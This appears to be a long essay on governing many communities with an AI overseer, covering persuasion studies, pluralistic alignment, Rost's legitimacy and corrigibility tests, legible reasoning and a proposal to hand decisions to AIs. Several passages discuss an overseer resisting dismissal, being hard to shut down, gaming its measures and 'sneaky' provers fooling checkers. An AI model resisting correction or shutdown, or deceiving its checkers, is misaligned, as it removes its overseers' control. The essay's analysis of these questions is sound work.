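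This suggests a simple safeguard. The communities could require the overseer to write slowly and briefly when it discusses contested questions with their members. With present models, that might reduce its influence to that of a very good debater. But such a debater would still have unusual influence if it could talk to everyone at once, and a superintelligence might find a way to persuade people that doesn't depend on how much it writes.

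The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the last experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect.

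A lasting 1.9-point shift on one policy is also much less than a change in values. A man in the religious town might come to support a lower age for leaving after learning that children who leave at sixteen usually stay in touch with their parents, but still want above all to pass on his faith. To show that his values had changed, researchers would have to find that many of his judgements had moved together and stayed that way, including some on subjects the AI had never raised. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test for this.

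Their results do not show that people are safe from it either. If every conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, one conversation a week would move a person from complete opposition to complete support in a year. That is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the same arguments would become less persuasive with repetition and the person would also talk to other people. But nobody has measured the effect of talking to an AI every day from childhood, which is the case that matters for an overseer.

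### Three ways for one model to serve many communities

If a model cannot avoid expressing values, it could perhaps express different ones to different people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. Suppose someone in the three-communities example asks at what age a child may leave home.

A model with Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions a public finds acceptable, would give every reasonable answer. It would explain why the city favours twelve, the farmers sixteen and the town eighteen. A model with steerable pluralism would answer from whichever perspective the user specified, so it would answer eighteen when working for the town. A model with distributional pluralism would give each answer as often as the population does. If 80 percent of the region's people live in the city and all of them favour twelve,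 it would answer twelve in 80 percent of its responses.

Steerable pluralism is closest to community rules. Overton pluralism would suit the lesson where the town's sixteen-year-olds learn about their neighbours. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but it would work badly in a court because two children with identical cases could get different rulings by chance.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt and which population it should copy. They also report early evidence that the usual training methods, which fit a model to average human preferences, may make its answers less representative of the range of views in a population.

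Later researchers have found each kind harder to achieve than to define. For the Overton kind, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's listed views that people actually hold. Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for inventing opinions. If the region's people hold five views and a model lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 80 percent but its validity is only 50 percent.

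*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective to an answer may reduce another group's approval of it, and that longer answers are harder to read. The town's elders might accept a fair summary of farm life but object to any summary of city life.

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the steerability of 13 models on 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, using multiple-choice questions about how a given community would respond. Human experts chose the expected answer 81 percent of the time, and the best models about 65 percent. Newer models may do better, but Reddit is also an easy case, because its communities have written millions of messages that a model can learn from, while the farmers, who have no computers, would have left almost none.

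Another design, Modular Pluralism, gives each community its own model and has a general model draw on all of them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this design needs an additional model to merge the contributions into one answer. Whoever controls that model could play down the farmers' views in every answer without changing the farmers' own model, so the communities have less control over how their views are represented than the design seems to give them.

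### Public input and user-written policies

Companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. These efforts all collect what people say now, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would try to predict what wiser people would want.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed more than 1,100 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, turned those with broad support into a "constitution", and trained an experimental model on it, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the model showed less social bias on a standard test while remaining about as capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise,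 on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. Anthropic still decided who took part, how to combine the statements and how much of the result to use.

OpenAI's collective alignment project of 2025 was closer to a consultation, since OpenAI made the final decisions. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed the document in some places where the two differed but declined other changes, including one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular groups. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about persuasion, refusing that change was probably wise.

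OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released later in 2025, lets users write their own policy, such as a forum's rules on insults. The user gives the model the policy and a message, and the model judges whether the message breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. The user then decides whether to delete the message, warn its author or ignore the model's judgment. Users can change a rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. OpenAI published the model itself, so a community can run it on its own computers, and OpenAI cannot switch those copies off or overrule their judgments.

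Of the three, this gives a community by far the most control. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed similar local AI stewards. But the model still has to interpret the policy. If the religious town forbids "disrespect towards elders", the model must decide whether a joke about an elder's singing counts, using a sense of disrespect it learned in training. Checking its verdicts may not reveal whether it follows the town's reasoning. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models applying different organizations' decision policies and found that, in one area, models had similar accuracy even though they followed an organization's reasoning to very different degrees. A model could therefore agree with the elders about a hundred ordinary jokes while applying a different standard, then disagree with them about the next.

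The town's elders would presumably write the policy, and the woman who wants to leave might have no say in it. A tool that faithfully applied their rules would make it easier for them to find out she had been writing to someone in the city. Community control over an AI therefore does little for members who have no say in how the community is run, so the exit right would still have to be a base rule.

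The tool also does much less than an overseer would. It labels messages and has no power over the people who use it. The town can delete its copy of gpt-oss-safeguard at any time, which it could not do with an overseer.

### The companies' discretion

*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes an interview in which MacAskill describes an AI's character as a neglected influence on how the future goes. In the full conversation, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI advisers, partly because many have no strong views and will happily follow suggestions. These advisers will have a lot of discretion, and "a handful of AI companies" currently decide how they use it. Wiblin adds that only a few people within those companies have primary responsibility for those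 decisions.

Competition between companies may only partly solve this. People who disliked one adviser's values could switch to another, but measurements suggest that they would find less variety than they hoped for. If advisers have nearly the same preferences, many of them could influence a society much as one would. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable, probably because companies train them on much of the same text. Wang and colleagues found that different companies' models ranked types of question in similar ways, with a typical correlation of 0.79.

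MacAskill places possible AIs on a spectrum from one that simply obeys, as a tool would, to one that pursues its own goals and helps people only when doing so serves those goals. He favors an AI in between, with mild and widely shared social concerns. Such an AI might help a person with a moral dilemma reflect on her own values, but it would not tell her that Kant was right about ethics.

Wiblin objects that many people find this creepy, especially if they imagine the AI's values coming from someone whose philosophy they reject. He also suggests that an AI with no view of the good might be the safest kind, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill thinks this is a great argument but is unsure whether it works. He replies that an AI trained on human writing may pick up goals anyway, so it could be better to give it decent ones. Training a model to obey every order might also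 teach it to imitate the kind of person who does so. He thinks this should be tested by experiment. An obedient AI would also still need someone to obey, and in the religious town that might well be the elders.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a position between the two ends. The company uses it in training to describe the character it wants Claude to have. Much of its guidance on pluralism and politics resembles Rawls's ideas. Claude should value pluralism, which includes helping people on their own terms, being wary of making the world more uniform, and acting in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept. On divisive political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself.

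The document also tells Claude never to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of others, who could refuse, as UniGov's soldiers could. Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse too. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. An AI that followed these instructions would have a strong reason not to help a company install an overseer in secret.

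It is unknown how reliably Claude would follow them in a real crisis, and Trhlik and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that good behaviour in one setting carries over to another. The constitution gives priority to human oversight because training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing. When the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic says it has this role because present laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. This answers Estlund's "what makes you boss?" better than a claim to expertise would, and it seems adequate for a company supervising its own product. It would be much less adequate if the product governed the farmers, who never agreed to those laws and have no vote on the next version of the constitution.

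## An overseer that cannot be understood or dismissed: the legitimacy argument up to 2026

Rawls, Raz and Pettit disagree about what gives a ruler the right to rule, but all three assume, without stating it, that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens can judge a government's reasons only if they can follow them, tell whether an authority serves them well only if they can assess its record, and contest an arbitrary decision only if they recognize it as arbitrary. Rost calls this assumption "cognitive comparability" in a preprint of April 2026. Nobody needed to state it, because every ruler so far has been human. Rost argues that if a superintelligence governed, the assumption would fail, and so would the requirements that depend on it.

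Rost considers a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligence has authority over one defined task, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that states keep their treaties. Existing governments keep every other power. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and they must periodically decide whether to renew it. He also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job. Self-governing communities would probably want an overseer on terms like these, so his objections apply to a good version of the idea.

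### Six tests for a ruler

Rost sets six tests and applies each to a human institution first. Five come from the study of government, and the sixth, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown), comes from AI safety research.

| Test | Question | Human example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to rule? | A secret algorithm used in sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
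| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it explain itself and penalize it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
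| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

Failing one test is enough to rule out a proposal, although Rost admits that existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly.

Many countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Legislators can still hold the bank accountable by comparing inflation with its target, questioning its officials with help from staff economists, and replacing its leaders. If an overseer claimed to have prevented a war, legislators would have no figure like the inflation rate to check and no equally qualified candidates to replace it with.

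Roman dictators are the nearest human example of corrigibility. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he refused. Where such restraints weakened, as they often did in the twentieth century, emergency powers tended to outlast the emergency.

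An overseer would have none of these restraints, so Rost looks for other reasons why it might accept dismissal. It might value human control, but building an AI that reliably does so is the unsolved alignment problem. Its design might make escape impossible however clever it was, but nobody has shown how. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be a superintelligence. Finally, it might conclude that it governs better when people trust it. An overseer with only this last reason could change its mind if it thought its dismissal was a mistake.

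Rost is more hopeful about limiting what the overseer decides. The danger is that its powers grow by steps that each seem sensible. If the ban on attacks works well, the communities may vote to let the overseer run flood control too. During an epidemic it might close the roads without permission, and people would probably approve afterwards. It could also argue that a quarrel over river water is a matter of peace. Rost suggests a remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle boundaries. The European Union shows how weak such remedies can be. In 2012, twelve national parliaments formally objected to a proposed regulation on collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission withdrew the proposal only because it lacked political support. The rules did not require the Commission to do so.

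Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination are harder, because no redesign of institutions would close the gap in ability. But non-domination may be more closely tied to corrigibility than he assumes. If the communities had a switch that the overseer could neither disable nor talk them out of using, its power would no longer be uncontrolled, however clever it was. Such a switch may be impossible to build, but building it would be a problem of engineering and psychology and would not require a new theory of freedom.

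A critic could say that Rost rigged the result by applying tests from democratic theory to a ruler he had defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could pass them. His better reply is to acknowledge openly that the tests assume democratic commitments, and to ask of each failure whether the fault lies with the AI or with the theory.

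### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on why people cannot follow the overseer's reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. Rost calls this opacity. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the developer had published it. Reasoning is incomprehensible, by contrast, if people could not follow it even when shown every step. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might remove opacity, but they would not enable people to follow incomprehensible reasoning.

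Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible. He argues that if its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot, it would lose that advantage by keeping to reasoning they can follow. But an answer can be hard to find and easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 may take many attempts by hand, while confirming that 83 and 97 do takes only a moment. An overseer might likewise design a flood defence by methods nobody understands, and engineers could still calculate the design's strength for themselves.

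A much larger example came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published it as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. No human could digest that much code, but within a day the organization that develops Lean had checked the proof and declared "full confidence" in it. Lean's checker is a small program of an older kind, far simpler than Claude, yet it could confirm the result without any reduction in Claude's abilities. The checker exists in several independently written versions, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

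Checking a proof is different from understanding it, and public reason requires understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they thought OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was technically correct but had learned very little from it. But people may later come to understand a proof that nobody understands now. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument of another AI proof from 49 pages to half a page within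 weeks. Reasoning that looks incomprehensible may only be badly written, so Rost's two categories are hard to tell apart in practice.

People also have to know that the computer checked the right thing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof does not match the ordinary-language version, so checking one may give no confidence in the other. The Riemann proof was safer in this respect because experts had already agreed on a formal statement of the hypothesis, and the checkers first confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. There is, however, no agreed formal statement of what makes a border fair or a risk acceptable.

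Making an AI's answers easy to check can reduce its accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained only to get school mathematics right wrote solutions that people struggled to judge. They then rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and also trained it in a "sneaky" role, in which it tried to get wrong solutions accepted. People found its honest solutions easier to judge, but the model solved about 60 percent of the problems instead of 80, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

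Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second model, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form with the same answer. The solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent, while a model trained by a method similar to the older one was right 22.3 percent of the time. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

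These results count against Rost's claim that an AI must give up its advantage to be understood, though only for problems with known answers. The translator also only has to match the solver's answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached it. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so an overseer that could give clear justifications for good decisions could probably give them for bad ones too.

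For many decisions, the part of the reasoning that people most need to follow is short. Suppose the overseer forbids the city's experiment because it puts the risk of killing the neighbours at one in five thousand, and the communities have set a limit of one in ten thousand. Anyone can understand that reason and object to the limit. The estimate might depend on calculations that no human could follow, so people would have to judge it by the overseer's record.

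Rost doubts that they could. The overseer's actions change the events it forecasts, so nobody can see what would have happened without it, and it could learn to score well on whatever measure people chose. The communities could avoid part of this problem by asking for sealed forecasts of things the overseer does not control, such as earthquakes in a region where it has no machines. A good score would show that it can forecast, but not that it is honest when its own position is at stake.

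### Checks that fail together

Institutions usually rely on several checks because any one may fail. Suppose people can hold the overseer to account by reading its published reasons, questioning it at hearings and imposing penalties, and each check fails to stop a serious abuse 10 percent of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three fail together only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

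Rost argues that a large gap in ability destroys this independence. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to face a legislature that can replace its governor. But if an overseer diverts a river and nobody can tell whether it had good reason to, people cannot assess the published explanation, ask useful questions at the hearing or decide whether a penalty is fair. All three checks depend on the same ability to evaluate what the overseer has done. If every failure comes from lacking that ability, the three checks together fail 10 percent of the time, as often as one check alone.

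Even slight dependence between the checks removes most of the protection gained from having three. In this illustration, each check still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but some abuses are beyond everyone's understanding, so all three checks fail against them.

| Abuses beyond everyone's understanding | Chance that all three checks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
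| 10% | 10% |

In the second row, even a hundred such checks would miss 1 percent of abuses. A new check helps only if it works without the missing capacity. For example, farmers can count how many of their children died this year, and a licence can expire on a fixed date whether or not anyone has understood the overseer's reports. AI auditors might understand more than people do, but *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) expects developers to build most legal AI agents on a handful of base models. The auditors could then make the same mistakes as one another, and perhaps the same mistakes as the overseer.

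### Rule that is reasoned, authored and answerable

People accept many decisions they cannot check if they know who made the rules and how to appeal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. He argues that this belief depends on whether the exercise of power appears reasoned, authored and answerable, and that good performance is not enough. Social media gave people far more ways to speak, yet many questioned why a few companies should set the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, might make Meta's use of its power fairer, but it cannot show why Meta should have that power.

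Where an AI cannot explain each decision, Abiri would accept substitutes. The overseer could publish stable principles that state what it will and will not do, and send a short, plain-language letter to anyone seriously affected. Institutions that people already trust, perhaps a church assembly in the religious town and the council in the city, would adopt and revise the rules. This is easy for community rules but harder for base rules, which have to be the same everywhere. Abiri doubts that any single global design would win recognition everywhere, but each community could adopt a common text by its own procedure. Anyone affected should also get a prompt review by someone impartial who has guaranteed access to the records and can change the outcome.

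Kolt describes how an AI could undermine even well-written rules. It might revise them faster than people could learn them, or demand standards of care no human could meet. It might enforce them so completely that it punished people before they could challenge an unjust law. A short, fixed list of base rules would help with rapid revision but could make perfect enforcement easier.

But public acceptance does not make a rule rightful. Abiri cites research in China in which orderly legal form alone made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate to people. He warns against procedures that exist only for show and wants reviewers to have real power. Under a superintelligent overseer, though, reviewers might have that power only as long as the overseer cooperated.

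### The case for handing decisions over

Some people think humans should eventually give up control on purpose. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blogger's personal guest post published by the research organization Forethought, argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough for a rapidly changing world. It adds that these AIs should be willing to revise their values in response to moral argument, since past societies committed serious wrongs that they considered normal, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first that did not.

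The post sets conditions for the handoff. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and have no wish to make their present values permanent. They should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the charge that this would disenfranchise humans in several ways. Almost all future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in control could deny a say to a vast number of beings for every human who kept one. Even giving digital minds ordinary political rights would hand them most decisions, because they would outnumber us. Humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. Voting may also be valuable only for the decisions it produces, and few people object that children cannot vote.

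The argument from numbers is serious if digital minds have interests of their own. But it supports giving them votes or protection, not letting a few wise AIs decide for everybody. Giving them votes would also raise the copying problem that Yudkowsky faced with his equal shares, since a company that ran a million copies of one loyal mind would control a million votes. The comparison with children is weak because children grow up and get the vote. The division of space would suit the three communities well, as they would hardly notice what happened in other galaxies. It would also leave people free to commit serious wrongs near home, a drawback the blogger accepts.

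The post also argues against a human veto, comparing it to a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But unlike chess players, who agree on what counts as winning, the communities do not agree on what they want. Even with an agreed goal, a veto may be worth having as insurance. If it would block ten good decisions worth 1 point each, but would prevent a 1,000-point loss if the AI proved hostile, it is worth keeping when the chance of hostility is above 1 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good the evidence of an AI's intentions could ever be.

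To avoid locking in the AIs' values, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff include a legal process for humans to retake control. This fits badly with the objection to vetoes, because people would most want to retake control when they disagreed with the AIs, and the blogger expects the AIs to be right in those cases. The blogger also asks why it is safer for humans to keep power they might later hand to AIs than to give AIs power they might later hand back. One answer is that people who keep power can still hand it over later, but people who give it up can recover it only if the AIs let them. This does not settle the matter, since human rulers have also locked in bad institutions, but it is a good reason to hand over power slowly and in parts.

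### Authority that expires

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions, including global ones, should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. He worries that advanced AI could make a commitment permanent before anyone knows enough to choose well. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

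An expiry date changes what happens when people are divided. If dismissing an overseer takes 60 percent of the votes, it stays even when 59 percent want it gone. If it instead expires unless 60 percent vote to renew it, it goes even when 59 percent want to keep it. The expiry rule is safer against a bad overseer but more dangerous if a good one is all that prevents a war. Holding the vote several years before the expiry date would give people time to prepare for either result.

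Renewal also partly answers the complaint of people born later. A woman can authorize a lawyer to sell her house, but not one that her daughter will buy in thirty years. Later generations inherit constitutions and treaties they never chose, which is easier to justify if they have a real chance to change them. How soon they get that chance depends on how long their elders live. If people vote from 18 and live to 80, about a third of the voters will be new after 20 years. In a city where people live to 200, only 11 percent will be new, and the founders will have half the votes after 91 years. The communities could count the newer voters separately to find out whether they agree.

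MacAskill mentions that a term could also end after an AI has done a certain amount of computation. An overseer that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would do 20,000 years' worth of thinking in a 20-year term, more than enough to plan for its own renewal.

### The vote to dismiss the overseer

In the three-communities example, all three vote to dismiss the overseer, which has the power to stay and predicts war within a generation if it leaves. They first need a count they can trust. The overseer would count fastest and most accurately, but it also has the most to gain from a false result. For 100,000 people, paper ballots would be enough. Two hundred people could each count 500 ballots in a day while observers from the other communities watched. Couriers should carry the totals by hand, because the overseer could alter a telegram.

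They also need to agree beforehand how to combine the votes. A simple majority would let the city decide alone, since it has 80 percent of the people. Requiring all three to agree would let the town, with 8 percent, keep the overseer in office against everyone else's wishes. Nor can each community dismiss the overseer for itself, because if the city left, the farmers and the town would lose their protection from the city.

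The overseer's prediction may be honest and correct, so voters should hear it. But it could also sway them unfairly, or come true because people who expect a war start buying weapons. The communities could let the overseer make its case once, in writing, several months before the vote, and print replies beside it.

If the overseer is right about the war, people who voted to keep it and children who could not vote may die because others voted to dismiss it. That is a strong reason for the communities to reconsider, and it might even justify the overseer in stopping an invasion after leaving office. It does not give the overseer a right to stay in office because, as Estlund argued, being an expert does not make someone the boss. If a correct prediction of disaster were enough to cancel a dismissal, the communities could dismiss their overseer only when they hardly needed one.

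Enforcing the result of the vote is the hardest part. Kolt warns that it may be impossible in practice to disable AI agents more capable than humans. Even an overseer that respected the vote might leave office with all its power intact, able to return whenever it liked, like Kramer's giant in the hills. To remove that power, the communities might keep control of its electricity supply, or have its robots stop working unless all three renewed a code each month. These measures would have to be secure against the overseer from the start, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

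The communities could at least practise dismissing the overseer. If it stood down for one week a year, they might discover that the switch was broken, or that their own courts no longer knew how to settle a dispute with a neighbouring community. A drill would be much weaker evidence about the overseer's intentions, because an overseer that meant to resist a real dismissal would lose very little by standing down for a week and could obey in every drill.

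A gradual dismissal would be less dangerous than a sudden one. The overseer could give up one power a year, starting with those easiest to replace, while the communities negotiated a treaty, trained a joint police force and filled the farmers' granaries. If fighting seemed likely, they could pause and reconsider. But the overseer would keep much of its power for years after the vote, and could use that time to change the communities' minds.

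## One overseer, many or none: the proposals of 2024 to 2026

Communities that dismissed their overseer would still have to live with one another, and some would grow much faster than others. Suppose the city and the farms in the three-communities example start equally strong, and the city's strength grows by 3 percent a year while the farms' strength stays the same. After a century the city is 19 times as strong. The farmers can then keep their way of life only as long as the city lets them, even if it never attacks.

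In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. A piece of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed, so most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice.

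Competition can also change what people want. If digital minds can copy and modify themselves, those that care most about their work may gradually replace those that care about other things. Even if somebody later stopped the process, it would already have shaped the minds choosing what to do next.

These pressures are easy to overlook today. Nuclear power is generally safer than fossil fuels, yet many countries restrict it more tightly and have not collapsed. But Assadi points out that modern people are unusually rich and that technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out every harmful custom, and neither condition has to last.

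### What could protect a slower community

Assadi considers three possible protections. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. Communities could agree among themselves to give them up. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals.

If someone gives each protection a 40 percent chance, assuming the other two are missing, the chance of having none is about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). To get that below 1 percent, they would have to be at least 79 percent sure of each. Assadi argues only that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one protection will exist, and does not defend any particular numbers.

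Agreements can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day, every boat moved along one spot, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced this themselves, which was fairly easy because a boat in the wrong place is hard to hide. Laboratories are much easier to hide, but Assadi suggests that AI negotiators, reliable lie detectors or ways of proving a fact without revealing secrets might someday help.

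An advantage for defence may only delay a successful attack. The farms in the example are safe for 78 years if an attacker needs ten times a defender's strength, and for 156 years if it needs a hundred times. The protection would be permanent only if extra strength eventually stopped helping the attacker, as it might if the two communities were many light years apart.

An overseer would be a world government in Assadi's sense, because it would control the use of force everywhere. But a ban on attacks would not stop competition. For example, two cities might both value sleep when a drug appears that lets people do without it. If one city permits the drug, its residents can work 24 hours a day instead of 16, and the other city may have to permit it too or lose trade. If it does, both cities give up sleep and neither gains an advantage. To prevent this, the overseer would need a base rule about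 the drug, or at least a way for the cities to make a binding agreement. Protecting communities' choices from competition therefore requires more base rules than keeping the peace.

Researchers disagree about how strong competitive pressure would be. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether anyone could compete with "locusts", beings that use all their resources to multiply as fast as possible. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that two competing states can reach an equilibrium in which both preserve their citizens' welfare. That is encouraging, but a world of self-governing communities would have far more than two competitors.

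### Deliberate steering

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas placed this problem in a longer history. Physics shaped the world first, then biological evolution, then culture, and none of these forces was guided by foresight of what would follow. People can look ahead, but nobody in the 1870s was aiming for a world with nuclear weapons and social media. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "deliberate steering" for efforts farsighted enough to anticipate and influence such forces. The "choice transition" is the point at which steering becomes strong enough to determine which new forces shape the world, and they think some person, group or AI will very likely bring it about eventually.

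AI could help people steer the future by improving forecasts and making agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. It could also concentrate power in one group, or fill the economy with systems that compete so hard that anyone who pursues anything except growth falls behind.

A choice transition does not require a single ruler. Groups with very different aims could achieve it together if they could foresee a problem like the sleep drug and agree to prevent it. Even a democracy with well-informed voters might qualify. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, needs one agency at the top, but that agency need not care about the distant future. So the three communities might escape blind competition without an overseer. But they would have to become good at forecasting and bargaining before one of them pulled far ahead, and a dictator with excellent forecasts might achieve a choice transition before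 they did.

### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, explains how the builders of the first human-level AI could become a world government without planning to. They would have to decide whose instructions the AI followed, and the obvious choice would be the project's governing board. If the AI then improved very quickly, the board might soon control a superintelligence that could do nearly all economic work, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would decide whether to give any of this power away.

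This depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how little the project needs from others. A private company is less likely to end up in this position because its government could take it over first. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

If the scenario happened, the rules for running a research project would in effect become a constitution for the world. The note therefore tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democratic governments under temporary terms, with fixed voting shares weighted by country. Fixed shares would stop a member from gaining power by increasing its population, which could grow very fast if it included digital minds.

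They would also become unfair. In the three-communities example, the farms would have 12 percent of the votes. If the farmers multiplied as fast as the Amish do and the other two communities did not grow, the farms would have 81 percent of the people after a century and still only 12 percent of the votes. Giving each person an equal vote would avoid this, but would let the farmers win every election by having large families. The note acknowledges the problem without solving it. One compromise would be to adjust the shares slowly and limit how much any community could gain in a generation.

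The note would exclude undemocratic countries from governing the project. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only about one more. This may be a reasonable way to estimate how many moral outlooks are represented, since each additional million people probably brings fewer new ones. But it is a poor measure of fairness, because billions of people would live under rules they had no part in making.

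The coalition would offer countries outside it large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. It has a selfish reason to do so, since frightened outsiders might otherwise steal the AI or bomb its data centres. But once the coalition had a superintelligence, it could break its promise with few consequences. Outsiders would then depend on the members' goodwill, or on some limit the members had built into the AI before it became so powerful.

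### Viatopia and the long reflection

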